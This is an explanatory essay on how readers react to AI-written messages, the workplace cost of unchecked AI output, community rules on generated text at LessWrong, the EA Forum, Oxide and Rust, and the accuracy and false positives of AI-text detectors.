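This calculation is based only on trust, but many people would disclose AI use because they think the reader ought to know. Readers mostly agree. Sahebi and colleagues' participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. The researchers had predicted that people would expect a disclosure to lower their opinion of a text, but on average people expected it to make almost no difference. They may have misjudged how they would react, and may also have been thinking of the sort of light help that did little harm in the work email.

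*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that writers were much less likely than readers to think disclosing AI use was necessary. One possible reason is that writers take too much credit for text they produced with AI. People thought disclosure was more necessary when AI had done more of the writing, but the writer's effort made little difference. Someone who spent all evening working on a letter with a chatbot may therefore see no need to disclose this, even though the recipient would still want to know.

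### Partners and parents

In a close relationship, discovering that the other person used AI can change how someone sees years of messages. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about using AI to communicate with a romantic partner. In one, a woman found out that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he gave her and for every apology over several months. The most popular reply was that his lying about it would be the dealbreaker. Another person felt tricked after sharing their feelings with a partner and learning that the partner's replies were AI-generated.

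Many of the senders in these accounts saw things differently, saying the feeling was theirs and they had only needed help putting it into words. One knew he was sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. Khadpe and colleagues' participants explained John's use of AI in much the same way, but they still thought his apology showed less warmth.

Some partners reacted well. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to difficult conversations they needed to have, and she decided it showed he cared. Another couple kept arguing about chores, so they asked ChatGPT in voice mode to explain each of them to the other, and neither could feel deceived because both were present.

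Wang and Luppi found far more negative reactions to disclosure than positive ones, but this is weak evidence of how common each is among couples. They searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", and someone who is pleased with her boyfriend's messages has less reason to ask strangers about them. They also describe an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2026), in which recipients saw less effort and authenticity in intimate messages the more AI had contributed. A brief disclosure from the sender only partly offset this.

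The best evidence that people can welcome a loved one's use of AI comes from interviews. In *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people who had asked AI for advice about communicating with others. Most said they would take it as a sign of real effort if somebody used AI this way to communicate with them. One woman nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. "My mom was working so hard to get closer to me," she said.

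A few disagreed, although they used AI for the same purpose themselves. One said it felt like taking a shortcut in building a relationship with her, and another called it perfunctory.

These interviews conflict with the experiments less than they seem to, because the mother asked for advice, whereas Alex sent a chatbot's words. Wan and Hwang's interviewees generally disliked using generated wording with friends and partners, and preferred to take an idea from AI and put it in their own words. They also knew from experience that asking for advice takes time. If you describe a quarrel to a chatbot, consider what the other person might have felt, and then write your own message, you have done most of the thinking that an apology is supposed to show.

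The participants were also an unusual group. All were between 19 and 30, most were Chinese, and all had chosen to use AI for this purpose, so they had some reason to think well of others who did. Most were probably imagining how they would feel as recipients, since Wan and Hwang studied people who consult AI and did not interview the recipients.

### Imagined messages and real ones

The experiments share a weakness: their participants imagined receiving a message from someone they had never met. You usually know a friend well before he apologises, and years of kindness should count for more than one generated text. But getting one from him may also hurt more than imagining one from a stranger. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

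Readers seem to have been more suspicious when money was at stake. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, people who knew that AI was a possibility gave Alex's cover letter the most benefit of the doubt, as if the chance of AI use were only 14%. Yet employers on Freelancer.com started to discount well-tailored letters within a month of the website launching its AI tool. An employer there can compare many applications for the same job and notice that they have all become equally good, whereas Zhu and Molnar's participants read one letter and were not hiring anyone. Readers may learn to distrust a kind of message when they see a lot of it, but still believe an occasional apology from a friend.

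Most of the participants were Americans who take part in online studies for a small payment. Nakano and colleagues found a similar penalty in Japan, so the result is less likely to be specific to the United States. Still, neither group is a random sample of its country, and people elsewhere may care more about a correct and polite message than about one in the sender's own words.

The messages were also short, and participants couldn't reply to them. Normally, a recipient with doubts can ask a question, and the answer may reassure her or reveal that the sender used AI.

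Zhu and Molnar, Khadpe and colleagues, and Nakano and colleagues used AI-generated texts for every group, including the people who believed that a person had written them. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of the belief, because the words stay the same. But it doesn't show whether someone would do better to send his own clumsy apology or a chatbot's polished one. The polished one might do better as long as nobody finds out, though the experiments suggest that the recipient would then be forgiving him partly for effort he didn't make.

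Attitudes may also have changed since Zhu and Molnar ran their second experiment in mid-2025. Many more people have since had the chance to discover that a friend's message came from a chatbot. Molnar is now testing whether bad experiences of this kind, or higher stakes, make people more suspicious.

If recipients become more suspicious of AI use, fewer will be fooled, but they will also suspect senders who write their own messages. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, merely raising the possibility of AI use lowered people's opinion of the sender, Alex, from 0.43 to 0.13. The drop would have been just as large if Alex had written the message without a chatbot.

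People could lose less trust in someone known to use AI as the practice becomes normal, if the explanation in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) is right. They propose that disclosure first makes a person's way of working seem unusual. Others then think the person is less committed to the work and less authentic, and so trust them less. The results of an experiment and a replication fitted this sequence, though the order of the steps is harder to establish than the loss of trust.

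But familiarity with AI has not removed the penalty so far. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, even people who used AI at least every other day thought less of a sender who had generated a message with it, and they were only slightly more forgiving than people who rarely or never used AI.

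## Why do people object even when nobody is fooled?

If a colleague asks what you think of moving the team's files and you paste in a chatbot's answer under the words "I asked ChatGPT", she may be annoyed even though you haven't misled her about where the text came from. The website *Stop Sloppypasta* exists to complain about messages like this. It defines sloppypasta as LLM output pasted at another person "unread, unrefined, and unrequested". In two of its three examples, the sender names the chatbot.

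At work, hidden AI use seems to be a fairly small part of the complaint. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), asking what counts as good or bad practice when a co-worker sends them work done with AI. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 63.6% said the sender should read and check the work first, while only 11.9% said the sender should disclose the use of AI. People answered in their own words, so some who didn't mention disclosure may still want it, though it wasn't the first thing they thought of.

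### One minute of writing and fifty of reading

Suppose a manager types a one-line prompt about next year's training budget and, a minute later, sends the 1,200-word result to ten colleagues. At 240 words a minute, each colleague needs five minutes to read it, so together they spend fifty minutes reading something that took the manager one minute to produce.

If he had spent fifteen minutes cutting the text to the 200 words that mattered, each colleague would have needed only 50 seconds to read it, and the total time, including his own, would have fallen from 51 minutes to about 23. With only one reader, the uncut version takes less time overall, at 6 minutes instead of nearly 16. But people object to who does the work as well as to how much there is, so she may still resent that he saved fourteen minutes by making her spend four more.

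One Microsoft employee called it disrespectful when a co-worker's message takes more work to understand than it took to create. Willison has a similar rule, quoted in *Stop Sloppypasta*, that he won't publish anything that takes longer to read than it took him to write.

The problem can't be only that a text takes more time to read, in total, than it took to write, because that is also true of a column with 100,000 readers. But those readers chose the column and can stop whenever they like. An employee can't safely ignore a message from her manager, and someone waiting for an answer has to read far enough to discover that the reply doesn't contain one.

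A long paste can also get in the way of people who don't read it. In one of the website's examples, a team is discussing whether to expand into Germany when somebody pastes a general essay about the German market. It has seven sections, and none mentions the company, its product or its budget. Everyone else has to scroll past it to continue the discussion. The website recommends sending a link instead, so that people can decide whether and when to read the text.

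AI-generated text doesn't have to waste readers' time. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human-written texts with LLM rewrites of them and predicted that the originals would take 117.1 seconds to read on average and the rewrites 115.6 seconds. The rewrites were shorter, but their predicted reading time per word was slightly longer. The study didn't time real readers, but its predictions suggest that a model can rewrite a complete text without making it slower to read. The manager's colleagues lost time because he had the model expand one line into several pages.

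### Who does the checking?

A reader who knows that a text is AI-generated also has to decide how much of it to believe. In *So You Want to Send Me AI-Generated Work* (2026), the journalist Yael Grauer explains why she will probably refuse offers of AI-generated analysis as the basis for a story. These offers usually come with dozens of pages, many full of errors that she has to catch one at a time, and each error makes her doubt the other claims. She would much rather receive one sound conclusion than ten of which nine turn out to be suspect. If each takes an hour to investigate, finding the sound one could take her a whole working day.

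Senders often assure her that they have reviewed everything, but she keeps finding glaring mistakes. She estimates that properly checking each write-up produced with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes 8 to 20 hours. She asks senders to give evidence for every conclusion.

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, says checking is so tiring because it has no obvious stopping point (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*). People generally know when they have finished writing something, but when they check something they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like.

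The sender can usually check the text more easily than the recipients, because he knows what he asked for and which documents he gave the model. He also has to check it only once, whereas if a figure in the training budget takes ten minutes to confirm, ten careful colleagues will spend 100 minutes confirming it. More likely, each will assume that somebody else has. Clients can end up doing this work too. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, mention that the consulting firm Deloitte apologised for several AI-generated errors in a A$440,000 report for the Australian government.

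A warning label doesn't help much when readers object to being left with the sender's work. Fourteen of the Microsoft employees complained about labels that ask the recipient to verify AI-generated content. One said it was as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME". Martsinovich has the same objection to a programmer who announces that he made a code change with AI in fifteen minutes and asks for a review, and would ask why the programmer doesn't review it first.

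Seventeen employees were willing to accept rough AI output if the sender made its purpose and unfinished state clear. One gave the example of a note in which the sender calls the work a prototype, asks for first impressions, and lists what they will check before the next version. With this note, as with the warning label, the recipient knows that the output is AI-generated, but the sender still does the checking.

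### How much time does it cost?

Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to check, interpret or redo it. BetterUp says the researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025. They asked whether people had received workslop in the past month, how long they had spent dealing with it, and how it had changed their view of the colleague who sent it.

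BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of respondents had received workslop, and that each incident took an average of about two hours to deal with. It puts the cost at $186 per employee per month, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 employees would give about $22 million a year.

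Most of the two hours may have little to do with AI, since people also spend time puzzling over memos their colleagues write without it. In Jacobs' *Stop the workslop*, Alex Liebscher of BetterUp says that dealing with workslop takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, as the article implies, the extra cost is about $31 a month, and the $9 million falls to $1.5 million. These figures could be too low, because some senders would not have written anything without AI.

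The survey relied on people's memories of how long things took. Recipients had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, so they may have counted some bad memos that people wrote and missed some that chatbots wrote. BetterUp also has an interest in the result because it presents its own training platform as part of the solution.

The evidence from 2026 is somewhat better. *Workslop*, a preprint by the same team, describes a representative survey of 962 American desk workers, of whom 38% said they had received workslop. Those recipients lost an average of about 3.4 hours a month to it. Averaged over all the workers surveyed, the loss was 1.3 hours a month, or less than 1% of a full-time job. More than half (52.7%) admitted to sending some. Business Report's *The rise of 'workslop'* adds that in the team's survey of 1,150 workers, one in ten said that at least half of the AI-generated material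 they sent to co-workers was low quality or unhelpful. These admissions are useful evidence because senders know whether they used AI and have little reason to exaggerate how bad their work was.

Choudhuri and colleagues provide evidence from outside the team that coined the word. In their survey, 187 people (18.9%) complained without prompting that senders had moved work onto them. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and so has little reason to invent this complaint. But the survey covered a single technology company, people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, and it did not measure how much time anyone lost. The complaint is clearly common, but how much time recipients lose is still uncertain because no one in these studies timed them at work.

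### An answer the recipient could have got herself

People who ask a colleague a question usually want something the colleague knows. In another example from *Stop Sloppypasta*, somebody asks why fewer customers have been opening the company's emails since the team changed the subject line format. A co-worker pastes in ChatGPT's list of common causes, which doesn't mention the change. Someone who worked on the new format could have been far more useful with one sentence, such as "Phones cut off the new subject lines before the offer."

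One Microsoft employee asked colleagues to assume that he or she had already tried the AI, and compared pasted AI answers to "let me google that for you" links, which people used to send to mock someone for asking a question that a search engine could answer. According to the website, the pasted answer is worse because the link was obviously a joke and took no time to ignore. Another employee complained about co-workers who are supposed to review code but just run a generic AI review, which the employee could have done without them.

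Niklas Gruhn calls people who relay AI output like this "meat proxies", after the proxy servers that pass messages between computers. Willison (2026), in *Don't be a meat proxy*, summarises Gruhn's advice, which is to use AI but to read, understand and check what it produces before replying in your own words. Rewriting the answer gives the recipient some evidence that you read, understood and checked it.

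Checking a chatbot's answer can help the reader even if the sender doesn't rewrite it. If a technician tries a chatbot's repair on the broken server and it works, he can send his colleague the commands unchanged and add that they worked, which the colleague could not have learned from the chatbot. A sender may also contribute by asking a better question. A housing lawyer, for example, will know which clause of a lease to ask a chatbot about when the tenant may not.

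The same behaviour is much more irritating when the recipient knows more than the sender. One Microsoft employee, whose field was law, found it insulting when a co-worker used an AI-generated legal analysis to argue with them.

### "Just send me the prompt"

When a model expands a short thought into a long text, readers have to pick the thought out of it, so some would rather see the prompt. Suppose an office manager types, "Tell everyone the building is closed on Friday for electrical work and they should take their laptops home." A model could turn this into four polite paragraphs, but the staff need only the sentence he typed.

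In *Just Posting Some Prompts*, Panickssery quotes two people who want to see the prompt for different reasons. Jacob Falkovich thinks LLMs write well enough if you tell them exactly what you want to say, to whom, and why it matters to you. But he thinks that by then you have written something worth reading, and he would rather read that than the model's version. Byrne Hobart is happy to read a model's essay, but he wants the prompt so that he can have ChatGPT write the essay to suit his own interests.

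Panickssery had never seen anyone post their prompts, so he posted some of his own with the reports Claude produced from them. In one prompt, he asked for a detailed report on why people dislike paying for things by the minute. The prompt mentions the "flat-rate bias" and the "taxi-meter effect", but somebody who wants to know what researchers have found would learn almost nothing from it, because the answer is in the report.

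Panickssery could recover his original prompt for only a few of the reports. For the others, his post gives a "research spec" that Claude had written from his prompt. These specs read as if a person had written them to set out an argument, so a reader who asked for the prompt to get closer to Panickssery's thinking would have received more of Claude's wording.

Useful output can also come from a long exchange. In *Prompt around and find out*, Snyder, an experienced prompt writer, describes using more than 3,000 words of instructions over at least 15 rounds to make an 18-slide presentation, of which three slides were good. Reading the instructions would take more than 12 minutes, and the audience would still need to see the slides. Prompts also often refer to attached files or earlier messages that the recipient may not have. Even a recipient who had everything the sender had might get a different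 answer, because models vary their replies and companies replace them with new versions.

A prompt may also reveal more than the sender would like. The professor who asked ChatGPT for "really nice feedback" did not mean Marie to see those words, but she learned more from them than from the feedback.

So demanding the prompt every time would be a mistake, but a sender can check whether the prompt alone would be enough before sending a message. If it contains everything the reader needs, he should tidy it up and send that. If he learned something during a long exchange with a model, he can state it, for example that only one of four suppliers delivers on Saturdays, and attach the full comparison for anyone who wants it.

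### Feeling unworthy of someone's time

Some recipients would object even to a short, accurate AI-written message, because they take it to mean the sender didn't think they were worth the effort. In Choudhuri and colleagues' survey, 58 people objected to using AI for personal communication or for assessing co-workers without their knowledge. One said that an AI-written message "just shows me that I'm not important enough" for the sender to write an email.

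In a study by Nakano and colleagues, Japanese participants were told how much of each text AI had written. They made 103 comments about laziness or lack of effort, and 77 of these were about texts that AI was said to have written at least half of.

Grauer decides how much time to give people based on the effort they make. When she has time, she answers career questions from students and newcomers for free, but asks them to write the questions themselves. Anyone who wants her to answer questions written by a chatbot can pay for a consulting session. If someone shares AI output on a subject they are discussing with her, she will politely skim it, but she is more interested in what the person has to say.

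Senders seem to worry much less about effort. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used an LLM to sort 1,250 short interviews about AI at work. They counted 822 cases of workers letting AI hide their effort, attention or uncertainty, and 50 of workers trying to prevent it. When AI could hide the worker's own voice, or leave them unable to stand behind the work, the figures were 464 and 344. Evidently, many workers took care that a message still sounded like them, but very few minded concealing how little work had gone into it.

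The recipient may still be wrong to feel snubbed. *Stop Sloppypasta* accepts that the person who pasted the essay about Germany wanted to help. In the *Workslop* survey, sending such work was more common among people whose employers encouraged AI use, who had little control over how they used it, and who felt less safe speaking up at work. One Microsoft employee admitted to dumping work into AI "because they tell me to". Not all bosses approve of the results, though. Southern (2026), in *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*, reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has complained about unreviewed AI output being passed to other people.

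A recipient can object to the extra work without assuming that the sender looks down on her. She might reply, "Which of these points do you think applies to us?", which gives a well-meaning colleague a chance to help. The sender can also avoid the problem by asking before sending the text, as Martsinovich suggests, so that the recipient can decide whether it is worth her time.

### When the reader uses AI too

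A sender might say that none of this matters much now, because the recipients can have AI shorten what he sends. If each of the ten colleagues reads a 100-word summary of the 1,200 words about the training budget, they will spend about four minutes reading in total instead of fifty. Using a summary is also a sensible way to deal with a long report, whoever wrote it.

But if the manager's prompt was 20 words long, a summary can recover at most those 20 words of his own thinking, and sending the prompt itself would have been less work for everyone. Anything else in the summary came from the first model, and his colleagues can't tell which points he cares about.

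Meaning can also get lost. Suppose the prompt says that the training will go ahead "if sales recover", and that each model has a 90% chance of keeping this condition. Any one colleague then has an 81% chance of seeing it, because both the long text and the summary must keep it. If the ten summaries succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten colleagues see the condition is only about 31%. At least one of them will probably believe that the manager has promised the training.

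An AI-written email stays on file even if no person has read it. If a supplier's AI-written email promises delivery by 1 March and the customer's summary leaves out the date, both sides may be unaware of the promise until they argue over a late delivery. Two AI assistants arranging a meeting can do little harm of this kind, because both people will see the time in their calendars and can object if it doesn't suit them.

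## What rules have been adopted, and can they be enforced?

Communities and employers have mostly tried four kinds of rule about generated text. Some let people post it once they have improved it, and others require a label. The computer company Oxide keeps generated text out of personal writing, while the developers of the programming language Rust allow LLMs for some tasks and ban them for others. To catch violations, moderators usually rely on AI-text detectors, which can wrongly flag honest writers.

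### Improving it before posting

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern suggests that LessWrong and similar communities let people post a model's output unedited only if the point is to show what the model writes. Otherwise, they must improve it first. If a model answered a question, the person posting the answer must check that its references exist and support its claims. If a model edited an essay, the author must check that the edits made it better. Gwern would treat posts that break these rules as spam and ban people for them.

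Like Willison, Gwern thinks an author should never put much less effort into writing a comment than its readers will put into reading it. The person posting also has to add something a chatbot's answer lacks, for example by comparing several models' answers and throwing out the bad ones.

This rule deals well with wasted time, and nobody has to decide how much AI use is too much. But a moderator can't tell whether anyone checked a fluent, accurate comment. Under the rule, readers also don't learn where the words came from, so a carefully improved post could still mislead them about its author.

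### LessWrong's change of policy

LessWrong adopted a similar rule in March 2025. It barred first-time writers from using any AI text, but allowed established users to include it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guideline, they were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word post. They also had to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Unedited AI text could go in a labelled section, collapsed by default, if the post made sense without it.

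At 240 words a minute, reading 50 words takes about 12 seconds, so the guideline left time to read a draft nearly five times, or to read it once and spend the remaining time editing. But nobody could check how long an author had spent. Time is also a poor measure of understanding, because an expert might find errors in ten minutes that a beginner would miss in an hour.

The clause about style mattered most in practice. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, it amounted to a ban on LLM writing, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones.

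Since March 2026, authors have had to put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. This includes:

- text that a model wrote
- text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited
- text that a model wrote and a person then edited.

It does not include:

- text that a person wrote and a model lightly edited
- text that a person wrote using facts, arguments or examples found with a model's help
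- computer code.

The biggest change is that a generated draft that a person has edited now belongs in a block, however long the author spends on it. Under the old rule, enough work could make such a draft acceptable as an ordinary post. The moderators make exceptions for authors who convince them that they stand behind the text.

The moderators did not define "substantially" and wrote only that they would know it when they saw it. One commenter asked about the phrase "having reached equilibrium", which a model had used to describe the commenter's experience. Another worried that they could no longer discuss a future post with a model in case it suggested the best term. A moderator replied that authors could keep useful terms and ideas, but that whole copied phrases, such as a chatbot's section headings, would count as LLM output.

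The site now also automatically rejects an established user's post, as it does a new user's, if the text outside the marked blocks scores above a threshold on its detector. The moderators lowered that threshold, so the site catches more generated posts but is more likely to reject human-written ones. Users are expected to put a quotation from someone else's article in a block if they suspect that AI wrote it.

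### Labels that software assigns

The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, at first asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves. Some added unnecessary notices when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others posted low-effort generated text and claimed in the notice that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. LessWrong's moderators had the same trouble with such claims.

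In July 2026, the forum replaced these notices with automatic labels. Pangram's detector scores each post, and the site shows either no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" and "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands because they did not want to depend on the detector being completely accurate. They also set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing get no label. Authors can dispute a label by contacting the moderators.

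Authors can see a post's label before publishing by saving a draft. This lets an honest author report a mistaken label early, but it also lets someone keep rewording a generated post until the label disappears.

### Rules for particular kinds of writing

Oxide bans LLM-written emails and chat messages, even if the sender labels them. It can ask this of its employees because it hires them partly for their writing, whereas people who join a public forum may not write well. Oxide also tells employees not to shame colleagues for using LLMs. It compares such shaming to interrupting someone's meal to object to what they are eating.

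When staff run public writing through the detector Pangram before publication, Oxide expects that a flagged passage will usually be a model's suggestion that the author innocently accepted while editing. If the detector is wrong, the author has to reword a paragraph but is not publicly accused of anything.

The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* covers the language's main code repository. Contributors may use an LLM however they like if nobody else sees the output. They may not post comments or documentation drafted by an LLM, however much they edit the text, because the developers think the draft sets a style that is very hard to change. Contributors may quote a model if they mark the quotation and their comment makes sense without it. They may also post machine translations if they label them, preferably with the original included.

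The developers are more open to generated code, which they allow as an experiment. A reviewer must agree in advance to look at it, and both the author and the reviewer must understand it fully. If more than half of the changes accepted in a six-week period come from LLMs, the project stops accepting new ones for at least ten days.

Unlike Oxide, Rust's developers don't accept generated documentation even if somebody has checked it. They want to keep "our shared social and technical understanding of the project", which people may lose if nobody has to explain the code in their own words.

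The same piece of writing can therefore be acceptable in one place and not in another.

| Rule | A person's draft that a model lightly edited | A model's draft that a person heavily edited | A person's own words, researched with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Allowed if the author checks the edits | Allowed if the editing improved it | Allowed |
| LessWrong, 2026 | Allowed without a mark | Goes in a marked block | Allowed without a mark |
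| EA Forum, 2026 | Probably gets no label | Label depends on the detector's score | Should get no label |
| Oxide, for an email | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| Rust, for a comment | Small changes allowed, with disclosure | Banned | Allowed |

### Is a label enough?

A label shows readers that a model was involved, but often not what it did. Several LessWrong users wanted separate labels for text that a model had transcribed, drafted or edited. One said that good writing by a person and a model together almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks. A moderator agreed that the blocks were too crude, but thought more categories would be harder for authors and readers to understand.

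Even a precise label about wording would not satisfy everyone. One reader on the EA Forum wanted to know whose words he was reading because he valued contact with the person. The forum's labels help him, but not another reader, who thought it worse to repeat a model's mistaken research in your own words than to post a generated draft whose reasoning you had checked.

Labels can also lead people to skip good work. One LessWrong reader said they mostly skipped the marked sections. Another was happy to see more text marked, because posts with even moderate AI involvement had never seemed worth the time. But a third said that Jan Kulveit's posts written with AI had nearly always been valuable. Neel Nanda said that if the site had made him label his popular posts, he would have broken the rule or published them on his own blog. People also tend to trust a writer less after a disclosure, so a rule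 that relies on writers to report their own AI use puts those who do so at a disadvantage.

A label has to be noticeable without getting in the way. LessWrong's moderators marked the blocks subtly, with a different typeface, so that curious readers could find out where text came from. Several readers didn't notice the typeface, and one nearly complained that the announcement had broken its own rule. Someone who followed the site through a feed reader saw no mark at all. On the EA Forum, readers complained that notices at the top of posts got in their way.

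Oxide instead worries that volunteering the use of an LLM "may implicitly distance oneself from the responsibility for the content". If an engineer sends a colleague an estimate of how many servers to buy with the note "Claude wrote this", the colleague knows where the words came from but not whether the engineer believes the number. A more useful note would be "Claude drafted this from the March logs. I checked the totals and would place the order." Rust's developers address the same problem by telling contributors they can't blame an LLM for anything they submit.

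### How detectors work

A detector scores each text and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Some detectors base the score on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's words are on average. After "The meeting starts at nine in the", nearly any language model would give "morning" a high probability. Models write by choosing likely words, so generated text tends to be more predictable than human text. This method can fail because people also write predictably, especially if they have a small vocabulary or are following a standard format.

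The makers of other detectors, including Pangram, collect human texts, have models write similar ones, and train a program to tell them apart. Pangram's makers also look for human texts that the program wrongly flags and use them in further training. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the company credits this step with the detector's low rate of false alarms.

Neither method produces evidence that an author can examine. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that a plagiarism checker can cite the copied source, while an AI-text detector gives only a verdict and a score. The score is also easy to misread. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) explains that a result of 60% does not establish that AI wrote 60% of the text.

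### What a false positive means

A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags one in every hundred human-written texts as AI-generated. The chance that a flagged text is AI-generated also depends on how common AI-generated texts are, so it is not necessarily 99%.

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a year, 1,000 of them generated, and its detector catches 95% of generated posts but wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. It will flag 950 generated posts and 90 human-written ones, so about one accusation in twelve will be false. If only 100 posts were generated, the same detector would flag 95 generated posts and 99 human-written ones, and more than half of the accusations would be false. If it wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human-written posts, it would make about one false accusation a year in either case.

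Even a low false-positive rate can lead to many wrongful accusations when there are many texts to check. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) calculate that at NeurIPS 2025, which had over 75,000 reviews, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250.

The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of pieces a person submits. A freelancer who submits 50 pieces a year to editors using a detector with a 1% false-positive rate has about a 39% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. But they may not be independent. If something about her style triggers the detector, it may flag her repeatedly while most other writers are never flagged.

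### How accurate are detectors?

The best commercial detectors rarely flag text that a person wrote without AI. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and on AI-generated versions of them. Pangram's false-positive rate was below 1% for every kind of text. The rates for GPTZero and OriginalityAI stayed below 3%, but an older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. These results may slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold to suit the test passages.

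One study of AI detectors suggests that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it will accept, called a policy cap, and then set the detector's threshold to match. Pangram was the only detector tested that could meet a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

Epoch AI tested the versions of three AI detectors available in June 2026 on 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-generated, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. (With zero flagged in 495, the true rate could still be up to about 0.6%.) All three caught nearly everything that models wrote from a basic prompt. But when the models had five passages by an author to imitate, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author.

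Pangram's makers report even better figures for their newest version. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, about one in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34% for AI text. The company sells the product, so outside tests deserve more weight. One of them supports the false-positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 webpages from a control period, when any flag was probably an error. The claimed rate would predict about one, so the difference could easily be chance. The miss rate seems to apply less generally, because the same detector missed about 29% of the AI text in a set of non-English samples.

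Detectors also give conflicting results. Of the 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated in the comparison by Russell and colleagues, GPTZero classed 108 as human. Whether an author's text is flagged can therefore depend on which detector an editor uses.

### Why rules that allow polishing are hard to enforce

Detectors are much less reliable for text that a person wrote and a model polished. Many conferences allow reviewers to use an LLM only for this kind of polishing. Saha and colleagues took human reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models improve the grammar and flow while keeping the content. Pangram classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI and GPTZero classed 3.4%, although the reviewers would not have broken those conferences' rules.

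A complete ban avoids that problem, but most people who broke it by polishing their reviews with AI would go undetected, because Pangram classed 74.7% of the polished reviews as human. When models expanded a human reviewer's main points into a full review, Pangram classed 92.6% of the results as AI rather than mixed. Saha and colleagues therefore think a person probably contributed to many of the 21% of ICLR reviews that Pangram estimated were written by AI.

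In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini refine the abstracts of published papers, then tested them with two AI detectors. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013–2015.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because the researchers asked for different amounts of rewriting. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the structure and content, and discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Karr and colleagues asked for better prose that sounded more human, with no such limits. If a model replaces most of a writer's sentences, a detector that flags the result is right about the wording, but teachers and moderators want to know whether the ideas were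 the writer's own or whether the writer broke a rule, which the detector can't show.

People who want to cheat can use a "humanizer", a program that rewords generated text to get it past detectors. In Karr and colleagues' test, over 96% of the AI rewrites escaped detection after a humanizer called Undetectable AI reworded them. Saha and colleagues used the same product on fully generated reviews, and Pangram still classed 92.8% of them as AI or mixed. The two studies tested different versions of Pangram on different kinds of text, so it is unclear how well humanizers work in general. But someone who openly asks a model to improve a paragraph may be more likely to be flagged than someone who generates one and disguises it.

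### What it costs honest writers

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a sample she had written entirely herself and learned that several AI detectors had flagged it. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that she told the client the work was her own but did not press the matter because the job was minor. She has since changed the way she writes.

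Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. The share was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino ones. These are self-reports, and some of the accusations may have been based on a teacher's hunch rather than a detector.

The best-known evidence that AI detectors are unfair concerns people writing in a second language. A 2023 study, included in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly classed more than half of these essays as AI-generated but were almost always right about essays by American eighth graders. They flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary, so a student could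 have reduced the risk of a false accusation by using AI.

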